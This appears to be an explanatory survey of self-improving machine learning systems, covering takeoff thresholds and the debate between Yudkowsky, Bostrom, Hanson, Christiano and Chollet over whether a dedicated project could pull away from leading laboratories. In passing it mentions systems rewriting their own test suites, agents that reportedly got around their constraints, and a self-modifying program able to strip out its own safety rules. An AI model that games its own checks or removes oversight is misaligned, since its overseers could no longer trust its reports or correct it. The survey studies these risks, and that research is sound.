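# Self-improving machine learning systems: takeoff thresholds and the oversight of experiments

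## What a self-improving system is, and what a takeoff threshold means

A self-improving system is a machine learning system that proposes, tests and adopts changes to itself or to the process that produces its successor. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from the British mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, through Jürgen Schmidhuber's self-referential learning programs of 1987, to the "Gödel machine" of 2003, a design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Those early systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, which made useful changes hard to find. Large language models narrow the search because they can read and write code and describe changes in ordinary language.

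Some companies and research groups are dedicated projects, meaning that their main aim is to build a self-improving system. Constantin (2026) reported in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that the start-up Recursive wants "recursively self-improving superintelligence" and that its own AI did much of the work on its first model. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, said in an announcement on Amazon's press site, "The clearest path to superintelligence is to build AI that recursively improves itself." In Japan, Sakana AI has set up a research group to redesign AI development with AI. Mainstream development is the work of the leading laboratories, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build models for general use and now rely heavily on those models in their own research.

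Two questions about a self-improving system are whether its gains could start to lead to further gains, and whether a dedicated project would then move faster than the leading laboratories. People answer both using terms that have several meanings, especially "self-improvement" and "threshold".

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold (the code, prompts and tools that let the model act on files and run programs). The agent completes 61% of 200 bug-fixing tasks, and the company asks it to do better.

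The agent reads the logs of its failures and finds that in many of them it edited the wrong function in a very long file. It proposes and writes a tool that searches a file before any edit, then runs the old and new versions on the same 200 tasks. The new version scores 66%, five points higher than the old one. Luck alone can produce a gap that size on 200 tasks, so the agent runs both versions on 2,000 fresh ones. The new version still leads by four points, so it replaces the old one, and the agent repeats the process with the remaining failures.

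Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes much the same cycle, with many lines of research running over long periods. Anthropic tests each new model with a smaller version of this cycle. According to its *When AI builds itself*, staff give the model code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make that code faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats the process.

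In both cases someone has to decide what counts as better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-improvement relative to an evaluator, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model acting as judge, or a person. If the evaluator is weak, the loop adopts changes that only look good. EURISKO, an early-1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, had this problem. According to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and discard unproductive rules.

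Systems also differ in who checks the changes. A person may review every change, audit only the results that pass an automatic test, or not be involved at all. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study the second arrangement, with a fixed evaluator and some human oversight.

### Three depths of change

The coding agent in the example changed only its scaffold and left the model inside unchanged. This is the shallowest depth and by far the quickest. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) estimates that designing a better scaffold takes seconds, though thorough testing would stretch a turn to minutes or hours. Ren and colleagues add that scaffold changes are usually easier to reverse than changes to the model. However, the frozen model limits what any scaffold can get out of it. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning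 its own scaffold to make some progress and then level off.

At the next level, the system changes the training code and data, and so the model itself. If the same agent finds that it writes poor database queries, it might generate 50,000 practice problems with answers that a program can check, edit the training script, train a copy of its model on them, and compare the copy with the original. Each round might take hours with a small model and days or weeks with a large one. The improvement is now in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so every copy of the new model has it, along with the effects of any mistakes in the practice problems.

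At the greatest depth, the system runs the whole pipeline that produces its successor. It might pick a new network design, gather the data, train a dozen small versions to see which improves most with size, commit the computing budget to a full training run, and write the tests that the result must pass. According to Ord, improvements to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, take months. If the pipeline includes hardware, the wait is longer still, up to decades for a successor to the lithography machines that print today's chips.

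Whether a system writes its own tests matters because Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish between "bounded self-refinement", where a system improves against a fixed outside standard, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, where it also changes the standard. A system could move from the first to the second at a shallower depth by editing its own test suite, but anyone who hands over the whole pipeline also hands over the tests.

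Letting a model think for longer uses more computation to search within what the model and scaffold already allow. Nothing carries over to the next task, so it belongs to none of the three depths. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that an auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will miss a rewritten scaffold.

### Improving once and becoming a better improver

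A system can run the loop for a long time without getting better at running it. In Anthropic's speed test, for example, Claude speeds up code that trains a small separate model, so doing well on the test doesn't make Claude better at the next attempt. In the scaffold example, a tool for searching long files helps with customers' bugs, but it helps with the next round of self-improvement only if that round involves long files.

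Recursive self-improvement occurs when each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. Ord uses the term for processes that fizzle out as well as for ones that explode. They can fizzle out because research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a system takes ten days over a turn, and each turn makes it 10% faster at research. If each improvement of the same size takes 6% more work to find than the last, the following turns take about 9.6 and 9.3 days, and progress speeds up. If each takes 15% more work instead, the turns lengthen to about 10.5 and 10.9 days. Both systems improve recursively, but only the one with the shortening turns amplifies itself. Even its speedup is overstated, because the calculation assumes that experiments finish faster whenever the researcher does.

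### Good's argument

The classic case for expecting an intelligence explosion comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that so few people outside science fiction raised that last point.

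Good had made the argument in a more practical form three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed to educate a machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had ever developed. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

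Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because making brains the usual way was easier. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if anyone could build one, spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent machine.

Good's argument has no account of pace, because he did not consider how much harder each successive design would be or how long it would take to build and test. He also began with a machine already better than every human designer, so in his account the machine takes over the design work at the same moment the explosion starts. Present-day self-improvement loops begin with weaker systems that work alongside people. In these loops, the events that people call "the threshold" can happen years apart, or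 one can happen without the others.

### Three things people call a threshold

The self-amplification threshold is the point beyond which a gain in research ability produces enough new ability to more than offset the rising difficulty of research. In the invented numbers above, it lies where the next improvement takes exactly 10% more work. Economists write the condition as a ratio that must exceed one. This threshold bears most directly on a takeoff, a period in which AI capability grows much faster than its earlier trend because AI is doing the research.

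Other people use "takeoff threshold" to mean the point when the system does most of its own improving. Whether a system has reached that point depends on what one counts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) cites a small study that divided AI research into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. A system may do nearly all of one and little of another. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while its researchers still chose the problems. Claude was therefore doing most of the work as measured by lines of code, but not by decisions about what to work on.

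A capability threshold is a level of measured ability that triggers extra safeguards under a company's policy or a law. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one from Anthropic's safety policy. It is met when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

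A system can do most of its own improving without amplifying itself. The scaffold loop that levels off, for example, may run with no human help, but each turn still yields a smaller improvement than the last.

Conversely, progress can speed up for a while even when people do most of the work. In one example, a turn takes ten days, six of human work and four of the system's. If the system gets 10% faster each turn and the problems get only 2% harder, the next turn takes about 9.8 days. After about ten turns, the human share is so large that the turns begin to lengthen, unless people hand over more of their work to the system.

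If AI takes over the coding at a laboratory and progress doubles but then stays at that rate, the company has met the policy threshold, even though no gain is producing a larger one and people may still make most of the research decisions. Something close to this may have happened. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems where she works, though she took no part in that project. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. The range is about 1.3 to 3 times, so progress may not have doubled. Even if it has, the increase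 could be either self-amplifying or a one-off.

A small company with no such policy could also pass the self-amplification threshold without setting off any company safeguard.

### What "faster than mainstream development" compares

The phrase can refer to how quickly two efforts improve or to which has the better system, and these are easy to confuse. Suppose a dedicated project starts with a system one-tenth as capable as a leading laboratory's, on some agreed scale. If the project doubles its capability every three months and the laboratory every six, the project has the faster growth rate from the first day, but its system remains less capable for about twenty months.

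One project's growth may look exponential and another's only linear simply because they are measured in different units. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the usual measure of a player's strength, have risen roughly linearly, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

A few years ago the laboratory's pace was fairly steady because human researchers set it, but that has changed. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting further acceleration "as we approach recursive self-improvement", and notes that OpenAI now writes about its own research in the same terms. If METR's central estimate is right, a dedicated project running at twice the laboratories' 2024 pace would today be level with Anthropic. In the hypothetical race, if the laboratory cuts its doubling time from six months to four, the project overtakes it after forty months instead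 of twenty. If the laboratory cuts its doubling time to three months, the project never catches up.

A claim to be faster than the laboratories needs a baseline, which could be their pace before AI did much of their research or their pace now. Their current pace is the one that matters for a race, but it is harder for outsiders to see. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. So an outsider who compares a project's latest result with the best public model may be using a model that the laboratory's own researchers have already replaced.

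## The view that a purpose-built system could pull away

A dedicated project could overtake laboratories that are themselves speeding up only if its gains compounded faster than theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known arguments that this could happen, years before language models could program well. Recursive and Sakana AI now work from related ideas.

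### Seed AI

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky proposed a "seed AI", a system designed from the start to understand, modify and improve itself. It would begin weak, so at first its programmers would do nearly all the design work and give it small parts of itself to improve, each with a simple measure of success. As it got better at programming, it would take on larger parts, and each improvement could help it with the next.

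He contrasted this with human culture, where progress has also sped up because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to find. Human brains have stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years, whereas a seed AI would become better at improving itself.

Yudkowsky did not think this was enough. He argued that a system can keep improving itself only if each round of improvements lets it find enough new ones for the next. For example, a programmer can run an optimising compiler, a tool that makes other programs faster, on its own code. The compiler gets somewhat faster, but a second run adds little. He therefore expected a seed AI to need a good deal of general intelligence before it could contribute much to its own improvement.

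### The chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the ladder as a question about returns on investment. A system can use its thinking to get more computing power or find better algorithms, and either lets it do more thinking. How far this goes depends on how much it gains each time. He illustrated the point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

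When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is 0.9, 100 neutrons lead to 90, then 81, and the reaction dies out after about 1,000 neutrons in all. If k is 1.1, the 100 become 110, then 121, and about 260 after ten rounds, and the number keeps growing until something else limits it.

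Fermi's team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After a last pull of twelve inches the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. At that point k was only 1.0006.

The delay between rounds mattered as much as k. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been just below one. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 28 minutes of growth would have taken about a second and a half. Yudkowsky thinks AI could reach the equivalent of this faster reaction, because a system can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

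He adds that he is not arguing by analogy and that uranium is not evidence about AI. Fermi understood atoms well enough to predict which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for a self-improving system. But the example does show that a process can level off after every small change for a long time, and then not level off after the next one.

### Why the returns might be high

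Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it increased, each step towards modern humans should have taken much longer than the one before. As he reads the fossil record, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Mutation and selection produced these improvements without foresight, and *Homo erectus* did not use its intelligence to design its successors.

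He then imagines the same difficulty curve, but with each improvement in the design also making the designer more capable. In this case, a system too weak to find worthwhile changes gets stuck, while one strong enough to find them improves at an increasing rate. He expects few systems to stay between these two states for long, because even slow, steady progress would move a system towards rapid improvement.

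He also argues that systems could improve well beyond human level. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they write programs with brains that evolved for different work. He sees no reason why improvement should become much harder just past human level.

The evolutionary evidence is indirect. Yudkowsky concedes that it is hard to quantify and that engineers face different difficulties than evolution did. It counts against a sharp rise in difficulty between ape and human intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly good ideas in machine learning run out.

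He argues that a system with a choice should prefer quick software changes to slow hardware projects for as long as the software changes remain available. A gain of 0.1% an hour, if it can continue, compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year, whereas an investment that multiplies the system's ability by 100 in a year yields much less.

Yudkowsky guesses that the system would have to start out much more capable than an improved compiler, but well short of the mathematician John von Neumann running at high speed in many copies. This is a lower requirement than Good's machine that surpasses people at everything. The system could even make worse changes than a human researcher, provided it made far more of them and used each one in its next search.

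### Bostrom's fraction

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence (I) rises as optimisation power (O) divided by recalcitrance (R):

dI/dt = O / R

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes.

Bostrom expects optimisation power to grow during a takeoff unless someone deliberately prevents it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter, he reasons that a system near human level will attract interest and money, and its owners can buy it more hardware. Later, at the "crossover", the system itself starts to supply much of the effort to improve it.

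Suppose people supply 10 units of effort a month, and the system supplies one unit for each point of its ability. The crossover then comes when the system's ability reaches 10 points. The table compares two invented cases, one in which each further point takes 50 units of effort and one in which the effort per point rises in proportion to ability.

| System's ability | Total effort per month | Points gained per month if each costs 50 | Points gained per month if each costs 5 × ability |
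|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 10 (crossover) | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.22 |

Both systems pass the crossover, but only the one with constant recalcitrance gains points faster afterwards. Even that system ends up doubling its ability only about every 35 months. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, recalcitrance has to fall or effort has to grow faster than ability. More hardware can increase effort. If the owners ran ten copies that each contributed as much as the original, ability would double about every three and a half months.

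Recalcitrance could also be low. Bostrom imagines programmers who lack only one key insight and whose system, once they find it, might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level". He also thinks people overestimate recalcitrance because they judge machines by human standards, so they easily miss progress among systems that all look stupid to them. He concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is likely but does not rule out a slow one.

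In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader doubted that a system reaching human level would still have unread text or cheap hardware to exploit, since its builders would have used both on the way. This has proved true of language models, whose builders trained them on much of the internet well before the models could do research. Another reader asked where the crossover lies and how large the effort becomes after it. To leave everyone else behind, a single project would have to rival the rest of the world in producing what the system needs, and growing interest in a technology doesn't normally make one project that productive.

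### Why a dedicated project might get there first

A dedicated project can concentrate on AI research ability, while a company that sells a general assistant also has to make it good at many things that don't help with research. Yudkowsky points out that a system could be good enough at computer science to start an intelligence explosion while still being poor at, say, persuading people. One reader of Bostrom's chapter went further and said that the first program that is very good at improving algorithms could work on its own source code, an abstract task that requires no dealings with the outside world.

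This advantage has shrunk because the leading laboratories now want the same ability. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher".

A smaller project might instead find a method that the others have neglected. In Yudkowsky's account of how one system could pull ahead of all the rest, the system passes the threshold through a basic algorithmic improvement that no other project has. He expects people to keep building systems that search more designs than any equally clever earlier system, or search as many designs more cleverly. He thinks the next such system probably won't start an explosion, but the chance that one of them will over some decades is much higher. This is a reason to expect surprises from some project, but it doesn't make any particular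 company likely to produce one. A reader of Bostrom's chapter also objected that a single late insight rarely transforms a large field, and that one could tell the same story about any technology.

The project would then have to keep what it found to itself. Yudkowsky argues that the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep moving further ahead, even if knowledge helps produce more knowledge, because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply adopt what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees' gene pool.

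A self-improving system would be more like the early humans if its changes worked only in its own design, or if its owners kept them secret. A project seven days ahead could then build a lead that nobody could close. Its owners would have little reason to sell a method that worked within days, since they would gain more by using it. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that outsiders might not notice the early stages, because the system might need few outside inputs. But the essay warns that a project gains such a lead only if self-improvement is the fastest route open to it.

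Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting a single winner, mainly because he expected very high returns. He became less sure after seeing open-source chess programs improve faster by sharing their methods. He also noted that if a project checks each self-modification for safety, it may lose time to one that doesn't.

### What the dedicated projects say

Socher, Recursive's chief executive, sums up the company's idea as "AI is code, and AI can code." In the Amazon announcement of July 2026, he said that closing this loop properly would automate the scientific method, and that Recursive is starting with AI research. He expects the company's advantage to "compound" as its research loops run autonomously. He made much the same argument to Axios in January, before the company launched.

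Compounding alone doesn't settle whether the loop would lead to a takeoff, since savings at 3% interest compound too. Socher gave no rate of return in either statement and no estimate of how fast good ideas get harder to find. An executive announcing a commercial deal is also a weak source on this question, though a useful one on the company's aims. The rest of the argument depends on Recursive's research results.

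Sakana AI points to Japanese manufacturers, who lacked natural resources and succeeded by continually improving how their factories worked. It likewise wants a system that learns as much as possible from each experiment, so that its advances can build up on a national computing budget instead of those of the largest technology companies. It plans to build models designed for agents, have those models run an automated scientist, and have the scientist build better models. Sakana AI places its "critical inflection point" where agents write, test and verify the code of the models they run on.

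A system could pass that point without amplifying itself. Sakana AI also hopes for a different outcome from the single winner Yudkowsky describes. It wants self-improvement to become a public good and plans to publish openly, which would mean giving up the secrecy that helps one project stay ahead. It has also reported self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and agents that got around their constraints. It treats these failures as the field's central engineering problem.

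### A threshold of self-knowledge

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a system can cross the threshold only if it has a description of itself complete enough for it to simulate and rewrite its own workings.

The argument begins with a puzzle that von Neumann took up in the 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, but living things can have more complex descendants. Von Neumann concluded that below a critical size, each generation of machines is simpler than the last, while above it each generation can be equally complex or more so. His self-reproducing machine carried a tape describing its own machinery. It copied the tape, built a new machine from the description, and attached the copy to it.

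Zhang and colleagues apply this design to software using a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any procedure f that always turns one program into another, there is a program e that computes exactly what f(e) computes. In effect, e behaves as if it had a copy of its own code and had already applied f to it. Their procedure simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and rewrites the program in response. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program does all of this to itself. Its output is a successor that can repeat the process.

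Zhang and colleagues prove that a program that can rewrite all of its own code can turn into any other program through a finite series of rewrites, including rewrites of the part that does the rewriting. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it gives no reason to expect the changes to be improvements. They also prove that no evaluator can correctly judge every possible rewrite. Because the program can also remove any safety rule stored in its code, they want people to enforce such rules from outside the system.

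The theorem closest to a threshold is about what a system needs to make any edit it chooses to any part of itself. The argument is that to change one part and keep the rest, the system must write out the rest correctly, so it must be able to reproduce its whole code. A finite program can't contain a literal copy of itself plus anything else, so it must store a compact description and have some way of expanding it. The proof assumes that the system receives none of its code from outside and works out each edit itself.

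The theorem assumes that the system gets no outside help, but a company's engineers can easily give an agent access to its own scaffold, training code and weights. Zhang and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't cover such a system, which they regard as still dependent on external support. A dedicated project could accept that dependence if the loop kept producing improvements. The proof also assumes that the system writes out a complete new program at each step, whereas a coding agent usually edits one file and leaves the others unchanged.

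They conjecture that, in the formal model, sustained recursive self-improvement requires this kind of self-description. They do not claim that crossing the threshold guarantees better performance, and they leave open whether the change would be sudden or gradual. After reviewing experiments, they judge that current language models have only partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. A model's weights are also far too large to fit in the text it can process at once. If the conjecture holds for real systems, a project that designs a system to have access to its own workings, as Yudkowsky wanted for seed AI, might cross a barrier that stops general-purpose models.

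### The premises

For a self-improving system to set off a takeoff, this view needs the following to be true:

- **The system works on improving itself.** In the standard account, as Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, describes it, an AI would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib disputes that an AI would want this. A dedicated project needs less, since its system only has to carry out the research its owners assign.
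- **It can tell real improvements from apparent ones**, including when the changes affect its own tests.
- **Its gains make it better at finding the next gains**, by enough to offset the rising difficulty of research, and this continues well past the starting level.
- **Each turn of the loop is short**, and the system can go a long way before it has to wait for new chips or other slow inputs.

For a dedicated project to pull away from the leading laboratories, the view also needs these:

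- **The project reaches the threshold first**, through its focus on research ability or through a method that the laboratories have missed.
- **The laboratories can't copy the method in time**, whether because the project keeps it secret or because it works only in the project's own system.
- **The project's gains compound faster than the laboratories' gains**, even though the laboratories also use AI in their research and start with stronger systems.

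## The views that it would not pull away

Critics of this view reject different premises. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accept that AI could make research much faster, but they expect many companies to share the speedup. François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, doubts that self-improvement would keep speeding up at all.

### Hanson's thousands of small insights

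*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued the question in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, enormous rise in one AI system's abilities. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. People have always used tools to make better tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves unusually fast for a while. By his count, only three such bursts in human history have had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

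Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. It had a long head start on some of the most useful software of the century, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of a modern computer would have helped the team much. He thought good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

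Hanson regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many specialised parts. If so, there is no single place to improve it. A project that wanted to out-innovate everyone else would need better versions of thousands of parts, while everyone else was working on them too. Hanson compares expecting one project to do this to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and imagining that one blacksmith will create it alone. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because a project that sells nothing has less money to grow with.

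Hanson also wrote that the best competitor's lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and small when competitors buy from one another, share standards or can see what the others are doing. One early form of life apparently wiped out all the others, but farming and industry produced less extreme winners, which he attributes mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A better text editor helps a programmer write the next one, but it doesn't improve the programmer's brain. Hanson replied that he didn't see why an AI would build up more of an advantage than a team of people with tools.

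Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to their argument when DeepMind's Go programs improved much faster than many people had expected. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson replied that small teams often make sudden gains in narrow products such as Go programs. He argued that a system competent at nearly every mental task would be as broad as a national economy, where single innovations matter much less. He asked anyone who disagreed to collect data on software projects and find a kind of AI in which innovations are unusually large and general.

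Language models support each of them on a different point. One training method now produces systems that can write code, translate and do mathematics, without engineers building thousands of separate modules, which counts against Hanson's picture of intelligence. But several companies have such systems, as he would have expected.

In 2023 Hanson discussed a scenario in which one system outgrows all the others and its goals change along the way. He put the chance of this at much less than one percent. The project behind such a system would need an advance that was sudden, broadly useful and kept secret for a long time, and he considers each of these rare.

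### Christiano's slightly worse system

Christiano expects growth to become explosive eventually. In "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), he argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that is already changing the world. He made this precise by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his "slow takeoff" would be far faster than ordinary growth.

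The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at it will come before one that is great at it. Suppose a project builds a system that could set off an explosion lasting a day. Christiano argues that someone would have had a system years earlier that could do the same in a month, so the explosion would have started with that one. Applying the argument repeatedly leads back to systems that work about as fast as human researchers. At that stage, he expects AI to take something like a year, not weeks, to become twice as useful. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He accepts that gains could feed further gains, but expects the early rounds to be slow enough for others to join in.

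Christiano also makes an economic argument. If it's worth spending a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth spending half as much on one that could only transform the world. Whoever did so would collect the profits in the meantime. Christiano expects that by the time the most powerful systems are possible, competitors will have invested so heavily that few cheap improvements remain.

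He expects individual projects to make giant leaps, for example by adopting a technique they had been missing. He doesn't expect such leaps from the projects with the best systems, because they have already made the easy gains. If he is right, a start-up that improves at a startling rate may just be catching up.

Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people are at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day change their minds.

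Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a slightly worse system can have a much smaller effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain but far less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world. Likewise, the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical. A mediocre self-improver may come before a highly capable one, but perhaps only days before.

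He also doubts that weaker systems would have much visible effect on economic output. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if regulators then take years to approve it. He therefore expects the economy to stay roughly on trend until some system is capable enough to get around such obstacles, when a warning would come too late.

Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees in his essay. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could jump when something else changed. AI developers select for usefulness at every step, so it should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky accepts that AI may develop differently. But he thinks human evolution still shows that a small change to a brain's design can produce a huge range of new abilities, and that AI developers could come across a change like that.

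Yudkowsky's reactor arithmetic gives each of them some support. If k here is the average number of further gains each gain leads to, one initial gain produces ten in total when k is 0.9, a hundred at 0.99 and a thousand at 0.999. If k rose slowly, researchers would see the payoff from each discovery growing well before the threshold, as Christiano expects. If one new idea raised k from 0.9 to 1.1, they would get no such warning.

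Just past the threshold, with k at 1.001, the number of new gains per round takes about 693 rounds to double. That is almost two years if a round takes a day, and less than twelve hours if it takes a minute. We can't infer from the comparison with chimpanzees how quickly k would rise for AI or how long the rounds would be.

In 2021 Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would gradually improve, and that they would greatly speed up programming well before any takeoff. So far he has been right, and language models now write most of the code at some leading laboratories. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who said at the time that he wouldn't be surprised if coding tools stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that someone who allows for almost anything beforehand can't later claim that events proved him right.

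### The bootstrap fallacy

A much older objection is that self-improving programs eventually stop improving. Hall (2007) explains in *Self-improving AI* that many AI researchers used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the hope that a machine could improve itself without limit. Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, and fifty years of attempts since then had failed. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their designers had fixed in advance, and more general programs gained new abilities only when someone programmed them in.

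EURISKO and its predecessor AM came closest, but both stalled, partly because of search. Each new thing a program builds can be combined with the rest, so the number of possible next steps grows and the useful ones become harder to find.

A more theoretical argument is that strong assumptions about which patterns to expect let a learner learn quickly but narrow what it can learn. A fast learner is therefore likely to get stuck with an answer that is the best only within its narrow range.

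Hall did not think this made unlimited self-improvement impossible. Evolution has the same search problem, yet it did not stall at single-celled life. Scientists as a group also get past the limits of any one mind. One researcher may keep a bad assumption for a whole career, but others start from different ones, and some of those turn out to be right. He concluded that a community of AI systems could improve without limit if each was as capable as a research scientist. That is a high bar, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than writers such as Bostrom feared.

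One of his reasons for calm has held up poorly. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But programming is one of the things language models do best, and it's also the skill that helps most with building the next system. His point about communities still matters, because a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

### Chollet on brains and environments

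In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that intelligence can't be separated from its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. Improving only the brain is therefore like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else. In his view, most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, which civilisation has been improving for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

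He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. He took this to mean that general intelligence does not exist.

Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem, he pointed out, covers all possible worlds, most of which have no patterns to learn, and ours has plenty. He used an old rule for predicting coin flips to show that one learner can be more general than another. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this chance of heads on the next flip:

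(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next flip. It starts with equal odds for heads and tails, and will learn any bias the coin has. But if the coin alternates between heads and tails, the rule keeps predicting about 50% for each, while a person soon spots the pattern. The person can learn everything the rule can, and more. Yudkowsky sees no reason why people should be the most general learners possible.

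He agreed that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but nothing in Chollet's argument shows that it needs a lot. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any person. People with high IQs are weak evidence about very different minds, because all humans have almost the same kind of brain. By the same logic, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build a rocket would show that no human would ever walk on the Moon.

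These replies are good arguments against the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but they give less reason to think one is likely. AlphaGo Zero could play a huge number of games quickly, and the rules determined who had won each one. A researcher with a new way to train a language model may have to wait weeks for the result, and may then struggle to tell whether the new model is better.

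### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet thinks science is the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Science produced computers and the internet, which help scientists make more discoveries. But in *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast interview, he said that science uses exponentially more resources to make roughly linear progress. He cited work by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance of major discoveries from roughly the past 100 to 150 years. There was no sign in the ratings that important discoveries were arriving faster.

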